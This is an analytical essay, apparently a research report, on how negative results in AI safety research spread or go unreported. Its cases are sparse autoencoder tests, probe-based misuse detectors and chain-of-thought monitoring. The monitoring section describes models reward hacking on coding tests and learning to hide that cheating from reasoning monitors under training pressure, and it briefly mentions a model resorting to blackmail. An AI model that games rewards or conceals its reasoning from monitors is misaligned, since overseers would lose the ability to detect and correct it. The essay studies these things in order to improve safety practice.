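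These percentages depend on invented inputs, but Smith and colleagues reasoned in much the same way. They found their own result disheartening but not enough on its own to justify changing direction. They decided to put less work into SAEs because separate projects on probing, unlearning and steering had all gone badly.

### Waste or useful confirmation?

The parallel tests were mostly useful. Steering, unlearning and classification are different tasks, and failure at one is little evidence of failure at the others. Kantamneni's project and DeepMind's overlapped most. Both trained sparse probes on the same layer of versions of the same model, using SAEs from the same collection. In principle, Kantamneni's larger study could have included DeepMind's harmful-intent task as a 114th dataset. But DeepMind's team also checked whether chat data would improve the SAEs' performance, which the larger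 study had not done, and two people worked on both projects and could keep them from repeating each other too closely.

The delay in negative results probably slowed the field more than duplicated work did. Anthropic's one-layer study came out in October 2023, and the first negative result on a practical task that Kantamneni and colleagues knew of appeared about a year later. In between, researchers released a series of new designs and judged them largely on reconstruction. For much of that year, they could have compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes on a few dozen datasets, and the results might have changed what they tried to improve.

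In the comments on DeepMind's post, a former MATS participant recalled finding in 2023 that subtracting average activations worked very well for both classification and steering. The same simple method later performed best at detection in Wu's study and beat SAEs at steering. The 2023 results had appeared only as one figure in a long paper on another subject, and the participant now thought they should have been a separate paper.

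## Did published results change what other groups did?

The earlier estimates of wasted time assume that a group that reads about a failure will skip the idea. But the group might ignore the report, or it might have already been about to drop the idea, or have heard about the failure in conversation months before. So when a group changes course after a publication, that is only weak evidence that the publication caused the change. The evidence is stronger if the group gives the earlier result as its reason or reuses a specific setting from the earlier work.

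### After the sparse autoencoder reports

The researchers who had run the tests changed direction most visibly. In March 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would work less on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Ten months later, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) described detectors that need little compute to flag prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. Four of the paper's seven authors had signed the SAE announcement, and a fifth, Joshua Engels, had been a first author of the study that tested SAEs on 113 datasets. The team compared several kinds of probe with three Gemini models, and none of the classifiers used SAE features.

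Published results only partly explain the team's decision. Failures in separate projects on probing, unlearning and steering had persuaded the team, but members of the team had co-written the probing and unlearning studies and would have known those results even if nobody had published them. Only the steering study came from outside, and one of DeepMind's researchers had advised on it.

Anthropic kept using SAEs. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the system card for the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, the company built an automated pipeline that used SAE features for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The pipeline regularly sampled transcripts during training, flagged those where these features were unusually active, grouped them and filtered for worrying behaviour.

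Anthropic may still have taken the negative results into account. DeepMind's team still expected SAEs to be good for exploratory work, and searching a huge number of transcripts for surprises is close to that. For a danger it could specify in advance, Anthropic used a simpler method. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes detecting requests for help with biological weapons using linear probes trained on ordinary activations. Anthropic's own 2024 test on the same danger had slightly favoured SAE features, and Hoagy Cunningham, the 2025 paper's first author, had led one of the two 2023 papers that brought SAEs to language models. The negative results may have influenced the choice of probes, but so may the extra computation needed to run an SAE.

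Other researchers kept publishing SAE papers. Nobody seems to have published a count showing whether the number fell after March 2025, and a simple count would be misleading because many papers from later that year describe projects that began before then. Some researchers stopped judging SAEs mainly by how well they reconstructed activations. Of the 2026 papers described above, one compared trained SAEs with partly random ones, one checked whether readable features steer a model well, and one responded to the earlier steering study and compared its results with prompting. At least the last was explicitly a response to a published negative result. These three are a biased sample because they are the papers that bear on whether SAEs are useful. Any effect on funders would be even harder to trace because funders rarely publish their reasons for turning down a proposal.

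One of the stronger baselines did spread. For the study of 113 datasets, the team had built a probe that draws on the whole text by learning how much weight to give each token. Kramár and colleagues credit that study with introducing the design, now called an attention probe, and cite two other 2025 papers that used or extended it. They used it as a baseline and as a starting point for AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and keep the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve turned it into a better probe. So within a year of a negative study, other teams were using one of its tools for work unrelated to SAEs. Engels probably brought the idea to DeepMind, but that doesn't explain how it reached the other two papers.

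Late in 2026 some researchers questioned the premise behind SAEs, that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons are understandable, and estimated that about 90 per cent of those in one open language model have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately. In November Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

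The 2025 tests compared SAE features with probes that use all the activations together. A linear probe can work well whether or not single neurons have clear meanings, so the tests did not address that question. Disappointment with SAEs, including DeepMind's, may have made people readier to look at neurons again, but the fact that the neuron work came 19 months later is poor evidence for that.

### Probes that detect misuse

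Reuse of published results is easier to prove in the work on misuse detectors. Companies can screen for dangerous requests by having a second language model read the traffic, but using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25 per cent to the cost of running Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues instead trained probes on activations that the main model computes anyway, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get help with biological weapons. The better probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the main model's size, with almost no extra computation.

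The simplest probe averages over the whole prompt. Anthropic's team noted that this works badly on long prompts, where a short dangerous passage gets lost among harmless text. Its remedy was to score each token separately and keep a running average:

average after token t = 0.5 × (score of token t) + 0.5 × (average after token t − 1)

The prompt's final score is the highest value the running average reaches. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which five in a row score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1. The plain average is 0.104, close to that of a harmless prompt. The running average climbs from 0.1 to 0.875 over the five tokens, so the probe flags the prompt. When Anthropic's team used this probe as a first filter and passed only suspicious prompts to its largest classifier, compute use fell more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy.

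Kramár and colleagues adopted the running-average probe as one of their baselines and kept Anthropic's value of 0.5. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that existing designs performed poorly when the training prompts were short and the test prompts long. The team changed the designs instead of training on long prompts, which cost more than ten times as much for similar results. One new design, MultiMax, scores every token in several ways and adds up the highest score of each kind, so harmless text cannot dilute a dangerous passage. The design the team selected takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest average.

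The selected probe was about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probe decided the clear cases and Flash decided the uncertain 8 per cent, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the error bars were wide. Another setting beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Google used these findings when it deployed misuse probes in Gemini.

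Cunningham and colleagues had suggested this division of labour. In their own system, the probe could only clear a prompt or pass it on. They proposed letting it sort prompts into harmless, harmful and unsure, and sending only the unsure ones to the classifier that uses more compute. DeepMind's paper credits them with studying two-stage classifiers but notes that the approach is much older, so DeepMind may have got the idea elsewhere.

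Anthropic described its next system in the same month as DeepMind's paper. Like DeepMind's, it screens all traffic with little compute and sends suspicious cases to a stronger classifier.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | DeepMind, January 2026 | Anthropic, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the monitor reads | Prompts | Prompts | Responses, together with the conversation so far |
| Cost | Less than a tenth of using the largest classifier on everything | About a fiftieth of using Gemini 2.5 Flash on everything | A fortieth of Anthropic's own single-stage version |
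| Attacks aimed at the monitor | Not tested | The new techniques did not make them much less successful | In over 1,700 hours of attempts, no attack got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions |
| Use | Research only | Informed the probes deployed in Gemini | Refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic |

The results do not show which system is cheapest or safest, because each cost figure has a different reference point and the companies used different attack tests.

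Anthropic's publication gave DeepMind a working design, a setting it did not have to tune, and advance notice of a weakness. DeepMind would probably have built misuse probes anyway. Linear probes date from 2016, and several of the same people had found in March 2025 that a linear probe could detect harmful prompts almost perfectly. A reasonable guess is that the publication spared DeepMind weeks of work rather than the whole project.

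Anthropic could not yet benefit in return because its new system came out too soon to use DeepMind's designs. Both companies had spent part of 2025 working out how to put a probe that uses little compute in front of a classifier that uses more. Some of this work was duplicated, but less than it might appear from the table, because DeepMind worked on cyberattacks while Anthropic's first study was about biological weapons. Anthropic had also moved on to checking responses, which Kramár and colleagues list as future work.

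### A warning that did not prevent the mistake

In the third case, groups repeated a known mistake. Many models write out a chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before an answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, in which they used GPT-4o to monitor a more advanced model during training. The model had found two ways to pass coding tests without doing the work. GPT-4o caught 95 per cent of cases when it could read the chain of thought and 60 per cent when it could see only actions and outputs.

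Baker and colleagues then tried penalising a less advanced model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. A small amount of this training helped, but with more, the model kept cheating and stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. They concluded that developers may have to avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought, even if their models then perform slightly worse or cost more to run.

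Many researchers heard the warning. The commentary *The Most Forbidden Technique* turned it into an absolute rule. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues' *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025) repeated it and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect their ability to monitor reasoning. Its many authors included Mark Chen of OpenAI, Vlad Mikulik of Anthropic and Anca Dragan of Google. Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026 that they had accidentally exposed reasoning to grading, and Google published figures on what such training can do.

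| Developer | Disclosure | Extent | How the error came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April 2026 | About 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview; also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Went unnoticed while the two earlier models were trained |
| OpenAI | Later in 2026 | Several recent models, including 1.5 per cent of the training attempts of GPT-5.4 Thinking | A new automated system scanned past training runs |

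At Anthropic, a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought in three kinds of task: operating a computer through its screen, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some of these tasks, the code included a model that judges answers. The company was unsure how much the error had changed the final model's reasoning, but thought it plausible that it had somewhat affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

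Anthropic had made similar mistakes before, and Mallen and Greenblatt (2026) list two in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Graders had seen the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because the company had not clearly decided whether to avoid this. A separate technical error had affected fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic found and reported that error, but the report did not lead to a check wide enough to find another, at least 800 times as large, that was affecting the same model at the time. A reader commented that the larger error also affected 7.8 per cent of episodes for Opus 4.7 and far fewer for Opus 4.8.

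Mallen and Greenblatt of Redwood Research congratulated OpenAI on seemingly having avoided the mistake of accidentally grading a model's reasoning during training. OpenAI then reported that it had made the mistake too. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined OpenAI's evidence that the mistake had done little harm. OpenAI had found no measurable difference in rewards when graders could see the reasoning, and a score for how easily people can monitor the model had stayed roughly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected.

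The reviewer thought this removed about 80 per cent of the concern that the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern was about effects too rare for such tests to detect. Suppose the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only in those cases. That would be 15 attempts in every million (the review gives a figure ten times too high). The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing the monitoring score. The reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3 per cent chance that the training had hidden something like this.

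Google measured a much larger effect in an existing small training run, not part of any production model, that had put pressure on the model's reasoning. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61 per cent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October and quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

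If those signs track the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. In a similar Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so pressure on the reasoning probably caused the difference. One pair of runs cannot show how large the effect usually is. According to *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, earlier studies had disagreed about whether such training makes reasoning harder to monitor, so a company could have known of the warning and still doubted that a small exposure mattered.

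### Did one disclosure prompt the next?

Anthropic's disclosure may have influenced OpenAI, whose report came after the disclosure and the criticism that followed. A safety team that reads about a rival's error has an obvious reason to check its own training runs. But Mallen and Greenblatt had heard that people at OpenAI were already putting a lot of effort into keeping the chain of thought out of training, so OpenAI might have built its scanner anyway. Google's figures came out in October, and their timing is the only public sign that the other companies' reports prompted them.

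Another warning would probably have done little good, since people at both Anthropic and OpenAI had already signed one. Software errors caused the reasoning to be graded in 2026, and nobody at either company seems to have decided to do it. Mallen and Greenblatt guess that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks independently, with nobody responsible for checking them all. They also note that Anthropic's risk assessments relied little on reading the chain of thought, so protecting it was not a top priority.

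The companies lacked a routine check. Mallen and Greenblatt suggest reading 100 random examples of exactly what the graders receive. If 8 per cent of episodes are affected, the chance that the sample includes none of them is about 1 in 4,000. At OpenAI's rate of 1.5 per cent, that chance is 22 per cent. At 0.01 per cent, the size of Anthropic's smaller error, the check would almost always miss the error, and someone would have to read about 30,000 examples for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. The reader would also need to know that visible reasoning is a fault, which may not have been clear to everyone at Anthropic.

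For rarer errors, they propose an automatic test that changes only the chain of thought in a finished transcript and has the grader score it again. If the score changes by more than its normal random variation, the grader can see the reasoning. They estimate that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few person-hours, and that a process to catch most faulty tasks before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These are outsiders' guesses about a system they had not seen, but even ten times as much work would be small for a company of Anthropic's size.

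One reader of their post doubted that the exposure had mattered, arguing that the reward in an office task depends on whether the model finished the job, not on its reasoning. Another replied that a model acting as judge might well mark down an answer if the reasoning admitted to cheating. The automatic test could help settle this too, because it measures whether the reasoning changes the score, not just whether the grader can see it.

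A company could publish such a test without revealing its training data or tasks, and another company could adapt it in days. If OpenAI or Anthropic had published one with the original warning, Anthropic might have caught its larger error before training Mythos Preview. This is speculation, but it suggests that a warning about a hazard is more useful when published with a way to detect the hazard.

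The test would miss some indirect effects. Redwood Research notes that training on a model's outputs can also change how it reasons, and that new models can pick up habits from older models whose outputs they train on. Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's mostly because of indirect effects like these, and less because of the accidents.

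## Why do many failed attempts go unreported?

Researchers may not report a failed attempt because writing it up takes time and earns little credit, they aren't sure their test was sound, their fellowship has ended, or their employer objects. Nobody seems to have measured how much each reason matters in AI safety. The best numbers come from a survey of scientists outside AI safety, and the evidence about AI companies is mostly press reports and statements by individual employees.

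### What other scientists do with null results

The journal publisher Springer Nature surveyed 11,069 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025. All of them had published in a peer-reviewed journal and expected to do so again. The survey was not about AI safety, nearly half the respondents worked in medicine or biology, and the list of fields had no separate entry for computer science. Most respondents worked at universities and only 4 per cent at companies. Springer Nature recruited them through its own mailing lists, websites and social media, so people with strong views on the survey's subject may have been more likely to answer.

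The survey defined a null result as an outcome that does not confirm the desired hypothesis. This is broader than "negative result" as used so far, because it includes experiments too small or noisy to be conclusive.

In *Current practices in sharing null results*, Springer Nature reported that 53 per cent of respondents had worked on a project that produced mostly or only null results. Of those asked what they had done with such results, 68 per cent had shared them or tried to, and 25 per cent never had. About 32 per cent had told individual colleagues, 32 per cent had given a conference talk or poster, 30 per cent had submitted a paper to a journal, and only 6 per cent had posted a preprint. These percentages are approximate because about 1,200 more people answered the question about sharing than had reported null results, and Springer Nature does not explain why.

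Of the researchers who had submitted a paper on null results to a journal, 58 per cent had their most recent one accepted. So out of every 100 researchers with null results, about 30 had submitted a paper and 17 had their latest one accepted. But the survey counted people rather than results, so a biologist who presented one failed experiment and never shared nine others would count as having shared. The proportion of null results that reach anyone outside the group is probably well below 68 per cent.

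When researchers do report null results, others use them. According to *The benefits of sharing null results*, 13 per cent of all respondents had cancelled planned research to avoid repeating work that had produced null results, and 27 per cent had changed their plans for the same reason.

*Challenges in publishing null results in a journal* reports what Springer Nature found when it asked 1,489 people about the obstacles. All of them had null results and thought sharing them was important, but had never tried to. They could choose several answers. The survey did not cover AI safety, so the last column of the table is a judgement about that field.

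| Concern about publishing null results | Share | Does it apply to AI safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Journals are unlikely to accept them | 69% | Less, because researchers can post on forums and preprint servers |
| Not knowing which journal to send them to | 52% | Less, for the same reason |
| Other researchers are less likely to cite them | 35% | Probably |
| There is no incentive | 32% | Probably |
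| Co-authors or the research group would not want it | 25% | Probably |
| Peers might think less of the researcher | 21% | Probably |
| It takes too much time | 20% | Yes, though a research note takes less time than a paper |
| The institution or funder does not permit it | 9% | Probably more often at companies |

Researchers' fear of rejection may be more justified than a 58 per cent acceptance rate makes it seem, because they presumably submit their most convincing null results and some persist through many rejections. One medical researcher in Denmark tried 12 journals and had to make the paper sound less negative before one accepted it. A physicist in the United States got a paper into a fourth-choice journal, but colleagues missed it and still describe the idea it disproved as plausible but untested.

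### Time and credit

AI safety researchers can avoid most of that trouble by posting a result themselves, but they still have to write it up. A MATS fellow collected several accounts of company practice in the forum post *On closed-door AI safety research*. One leading researcher at Anthropic told the fellow that staff there were "generally very free to publish things", but that teams often weighed how useful a write-up would be against the work involved. Another prominent employee had said in late 2023 that Anthropic's policy was to publish safety research, though not all of it, even if this hurt the company commercially. Both were anonymous and describing their own employer, but their explanation is plausible and fits the earlier account of short safety write-ups at OpenAI that had nowhere to be published.

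A shortage of time affects successes and failures alike, but it can keep mostly failures out of the literature, even when a team has nothing against negative results. Suppose a team finishes ten projects in a year, four successes and six failures, and has time to write up five. If it starts with the successes, it will report all four and only one failure. A failure is then a sixth as likely to be reported as a success. In the model by Nissen and colleagues described earlier, a community will probably accept a false claim if that ratio is below about a fifth. With time for one more write-up, the ratio would double to a third.

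Teams have good reason to start with their successes, because a failure usually earns less credit. Publishing a negative result can even reduce its own citations. One materials scientist told Springer Nature that they had published data showing that false positives had sustained a line of research on removing sulphur from coal. Many people read the paper and work in the area more or less stopped, so hardly anyone was left to cite it. A physicist reported losing a grant for showing that a famous group's method was unreliable in some cases.

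Of 1,228 researchers whose latest null-result paper had been accepted by a journal, 20 per cent thought publishing null results had helped their careers and 6 per cent thought it had harmed them. But people who expected harm were probably less likely to submit such a paper, so this group may not be representative.

The credit for a negative result also depends on what failed. The negative results on sparse autoencoders attracted attention because many groups were using the method. If a researcher invents a new kind of probe and finds it no better than the old one, the result is much less useful to readers because nobody was planning to use the new probe. Low credit therefore probably discourages researchers most from reporting failures of new ideas. If the idea is obvious, several groups can try it and drop it without learning of each other's attempts.

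### Did the method fail, or the experiment?

Springer Nature's survey did not list doubt about whether the experiment was a fair test among its concerns, so it cannot show how common this doubt is. The evidence that such doubt matters in AI safety is indirect, and comes from how much work careful teams did before publishing a failure. For example, before reporting that sparse autoencoders had done badly, Smith and colleagues retrained theirs on chat data, and Kantamneni and colleagues kept building stronger baselines.

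Positive results need checking too, but a working detector is some evidence that the code works. After a failure, the researcher has to rule out bugs, poor settings and an unsuitable model, and may do all this for a result that few people will read. A researcher without the time may reasonably decide that the experiment was inconclusive. In the earlier example, a weak team's failure lowered a reader's confidence in a method only from 50 to 44 per cent, so leaving such failures unreported loses less information than it might seem to.

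Short fellowships make the problem worse. If a fellow's idea fails in week eight of a 12-week programme, spending two weeks checking the result and two more writing a note would use up the remaining time. The fellow could instead spend those four weeks on a second idea, which might work and would look better in a job application. Some MATS fellows get an extension, which relieves the pressure, but others go straight to a new job or back to a degree.

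This explanation is inferred from how short fellowships are, and there seem to be no public figures on how many fellowship projects end without a write-up. In Springer Nature's survey, 59 per cent of early-career researchers with null results had shared or tried to share some, compared with 75 per cent of senior ones. Senior researchers have also had more null results to share, so the gap may have little to do with short contracts. Some fellows do publish failures, as in the two sparse autoencoder studies from MATS, but those fellows had senior co-authors at DeepMind to help them judge whether the tests were sound.

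### What companies let their staff publish

Researchers at companies may also need permission to publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) attributes the report to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the company wanted to protect its lead in AI. The restrictions included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers had to convince several members of staff before they could publish. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that some papers were never published.

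Six months is a long time if the aim is to stop others from repeating a failure. In the earlier example, where three groups start at random times within a year, publishing a result four months after the first group starts would prevent about 52 per cent of the redundant attempts. Adding a six-month embargo would reduce that to about 4 per cent.

Most of these rules would delay successes as much as failures. But Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* cites former researchers who said DeepMind had held back work in which Google's own models performed worse, as well as work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A comparison that makes a product look bad is different from a failed safety technique, and the reports don't show how often the rules affected safety research. DeepMind's interpretability team had published disappointing results on sparse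 autoencoders the month before the article appeared. Those results may have been easier to approve because they reflected badly on a research tool rather than on Gemini. There seems to be no public account of whether the embargo still applies in late 2026.

OpenAI employees have given conflicting accounts of how much of its safety work the company publishes. Calvin French-Owen was an engineer there from May 2024 to June 2025, according to *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI* (Shibu, 2025). After leaving, he wrote that most of the company's safety work was unpublished and that OpenAI should do more to get it out. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had published most of its research on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). He thought the unpublished work mainly concerned more practical risks.

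Both could be right. French-Owen had seen many people working on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and misuse for biological weapons, and far fewer on theoretical risks. If nine-tenths of the safety work was practical and OpenAI published little of it, most safety work would be unpublished even if all the research on existential risk was published. Neither said how much of the unpublished work had failed.

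Gao had never met resistance to publishing, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had met it on several projects that drew attention to existential risk. Gao accepted that OpenAI had probably blocked someone in some cases, and warned that a typical employee might have a harder time. A former policy researcher told the MATS fellow that getting approval had become harder over the years, especially for papers that described a problem without a solution. That would affect failures more than successes, because a report that a safety method doesn't work is often that kind of paper.

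For practical safety work, Gao suspected a simpler reason: OpenAI now values improving its products much more than writing papers. A failed method can't improve a product, so its inventor has even less reason to write about it.

In 2026 the dispute over publication spread to the outside evaluators whom AI companies allow to examine their models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without the company having editorial control, and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of exposing trade secrets. Another unnamed person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, said that evaluators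 may need information a company considers secret to judge a model's risk, which can lead to arguments and redactions.

Anthropic and OpenAI both disputed parts of this account, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms until they were familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting approval over entire reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can disclose that it made large cuts. One source thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

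These talks were about the risks of particular models, and a review of those risks might never cover a failed research method. To prevent leaks, the companies and evaluators also discussed barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This could make duplicated work harder to spot, because someone embedded at both would be among the few people able to notice that the two companies were failing at the same thing.

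### Do companies hoard safety findings?

*On closed-door AI safety research* argues that executives may have reasons to keep important safety findings to themselves. A company that alone knew how to make its models reliable could advertise itself as the safe choice, and would have a head start if governments imposed stricter rules. A company might also hide a technique that works but costs too much to use, to avoid criticism for not using it, or suppress evidence of a problem it cannot solve.

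The post's author was confident that companies keep some safety research internal but much less sure why, and wrote that harmless explanations "may well suffice", such as lack of time or engineering work that doesn't seem novel enough to publish. Companies also have good reasons to withhold some findings. For instance, the negative result that a safeguard on a released model does not work may be unusually helpful to both other safety teams and attackers.

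One reader doubted that companies gain much by hoarding research on catastrophic risks. The reader argued that customers have little reason to pay extra for a vendor that makes a catastrophe less likely, because each customer would bear only a tiny part of the harm and would bear it whichever company caused it. The reader expected companies to hoard such research only if it also prevented everyday failures. The author replied that catastrophic risks and everyday failures are hard to separate. For example, a model that secretly takes computing power for its own purposes is a warning sign and also costs money.

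Even if the argument is right, it explains unreported successes better than unreported failures, because most of the motives it describes apply only to techniques that work. By hiding a failure, a company gains mainly the time its rivals waste on the same idea. If the attempt took one person three months, each rival would waste about three researcher-months, which would hardly justify a policy of secrecy at a company with thousands of staff. A full list of a company's abandoned projects would be worth more to a competitor, because it would also show what the company was trying to build.

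Embarrassment is a more likely motive for hiding failures. Another reader recalled that many news articles vilified Claude after Anthropic reported on it resorting to blackmail, and the reader saw this as punishment for being open. But companies sometimes publish embarrassing failures. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had accidentally graded their models' reasoning.

The post's main parallel is with self-driving cars. In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve employees of autonomous-vehicle companies who worked with crash and near-crash records. They wanted to know why companies rarely share these records beyond what regulators require, even though tools for sharing already exist.

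Two obstacles emerged from the interviews. First, the records take a lot of effort to prepare and reveal how a company builds its machine learning systems, so sharing them causes disputes even within a company. Second, the interviewees regarded safety knowledge as private property that gives their company an edge, rather than as something for the public good. One of them complained of the resulting duplication, with cars from many companies driving around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data over and over.

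The study shows that people in a safety-critical industry can think of safety knowledge as a trade secret, which makes it more believable that AI companies withhold theirs. But it is weak evidence that they do, since twelve interviews cannot show how common an attitude is, even among car companies. The industries also differ. Crash records are valuable for improving a product, while a failed alignment technique is mostly a reason to try something else. Car companies generally have to demonstrate safety before they can sell rides, so safety knowledge is more central to their business. And AI companies have published a great deal of safety research, including designs for misuse detectors that a competitor then adopted.

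### Which causes have the best evidence?

The table ranks the causes by how well the evidence supports them as explanations for AI safety in particular.

| Cause | Main evidence | Does it affect failures in particular? |
|---|---|---|
| Time to write up | Accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI staff; a fifth of those who answered Springer Nature's question on obstacles | Not directly, but teams tend to write up successes first |
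| Company approval and embargoes | Accounts from current and former DeepMind and OpenAI staff | Mostly not, though some accounts concern unfavourable results or unsolved problems |
| Low credit | Springer Nature's survey of other sciences | Yes |
| Commercial advantage | The Financial Times' sources; twelve interviews in another industry | Mostly not, since successes are worth more to rivals |
| Doubt about the experiment | The extra checks behind the published sparse autoencoder results | Yes |
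| Short fellowships | The length of the programmes | Partly, because a failure takes longer to check |

Low credit has by far the most data behind it and would rank first if the survey had covered AI safety. It ranks lower because journal rejection, the largest concern in the survey, matters less in a field where people can post their own results. Time and company approval have direct support from people who work at AI companies, but both mainly slow publication in general.

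Company secrecy also cannot explain much of the failure to report outside companies, since most of the very small organisations in the 2025 headcount have no product to protect. When such a group drops an idea without reporting it, the most likely reasons are that it had other work to do, expected little credit, or wasn't sure it had tested the idea fairly.

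## When is repeating another group's work worth the cost?

If a group drops an idea without being sure its test was fair, a second group that tries the same idea may learn something new. The earlier formula for redundant cost counted every attempt after the first as waste, on the assumption that one competent attempt settles the question. Without that assumption, the value of a repeat depends on how likely it is to find something the first attempt missed.

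### How much does each extra team add?

Suppose a method works but is hard to get working, and each independent team has probability q of managing it. The nth team makes a difference only if every team before it has failed, which happens with probability (1 − q)^(n − 1). So the nth team adds this much to the chance that somebody succeeds:

q(1 − q)^(n − 1)

If each team independently has a 30 per cent chance of getting a method to work, the first team adds 30 percentage points to the chance that at least one succeeds, the second adds 21, the third about 15 and the fifth about 7. Five teams together have an 83 per cent chance. If each team's chance is 80 per cent, the second team adds 16 points and the fifth only about 0.1. Long runs of repeats therefore make sense only for methods that even good teams often fail to get working.

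In practice nobody knows beforehand whether the method works. The next table uses the same strong and weak teams as before. The strong team gets a working method to succeed 80 per cent of the time, and the weak team 20 per cent. The table assumes the method had a 50 per cent chance of working before the first team tried it and failed. The last column shows how much a success would have to be worth to justify a repeat that takes three researcher-months.

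| First team | Second team | Chance the method works, after the first failure | Chance the second team succeeds | Break-even value of a success (researcher-months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Strong | 44% | 36% | 8 |
| Strong | Strong | 17% | 13% | 23 |
| Weak | Weak | 44% | 9% | 34 |
| Strong | Weak | 17% | 3% | 90 |

A strong team that retries a weak team's failure is more than ten times as likely to succeed as a weak team that retries a strong team's failure. Weak teams probably often retry strong teams' failures, though, because a newcomer on a short fellowship is unlikely to know what a company's best engineers tried and dropped.

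All these figures assume that the teams fail independently. Suppose instead that every team uses the same public tool, which has a 50 per cent chance of suiting the problem. If it does, each team has a 60 per cent chance of success; otherwise, they all fail. Any one team still has a 30 per cent chance, but the second team adds only 0.12, instead of 0.21, to the chance that at least one succeeds, and the fifth adds less than 0.01. However many teams try, that chance never exceeds 50 per cent. A second team using a different tool, with the same but independent chance of suiting the problem, would still add 0.21. A shared dataset or adviser can have the same effect as a shared tool.

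A large study can add little if its method is wrong, as a case from medicine shows. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people. His stain was unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria, and in the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found that one of these is the main cause of stomach ulcers. Repeating Palmer's study on another thousand patients with the same stain would have taught doctors almost nothing. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) point out in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* that two earlier researchers had warned about the stain, and that Palmer cited their paper.

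Shared tools can also make a false result appear confirmed. Romero (2017) notes in *Novelty vs. Replicability* that a false result will replicate if the original and replicating teams' instruments are miscalibrated in the same way.

### Does safety research check its results enough?

Independent checks seem to be rare in alignment research, although the evidence is thin. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers: four on training with human feedback, three on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and safety evaluation, two on interpretability and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim.

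Navaie coded the papers alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. The sample was only ten papers, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0 to 27.8 per cent. If a quarter of all alignment papers cited such a check, a random sample of ten would include none that did about 6 per cent of the time. A full study of at least 30 papers with two coders is under way.

The measure also misses checks done after publication, because a paper can cite only work that already exists and outsiders usually test a claim after reading it. For instance, the experiments that exposed a confound in inoculation prompting appeared months after the original papers. The pilot is therefore better evidence that researchers rarely arrange independent checks before publishing than that nobody ever checks.

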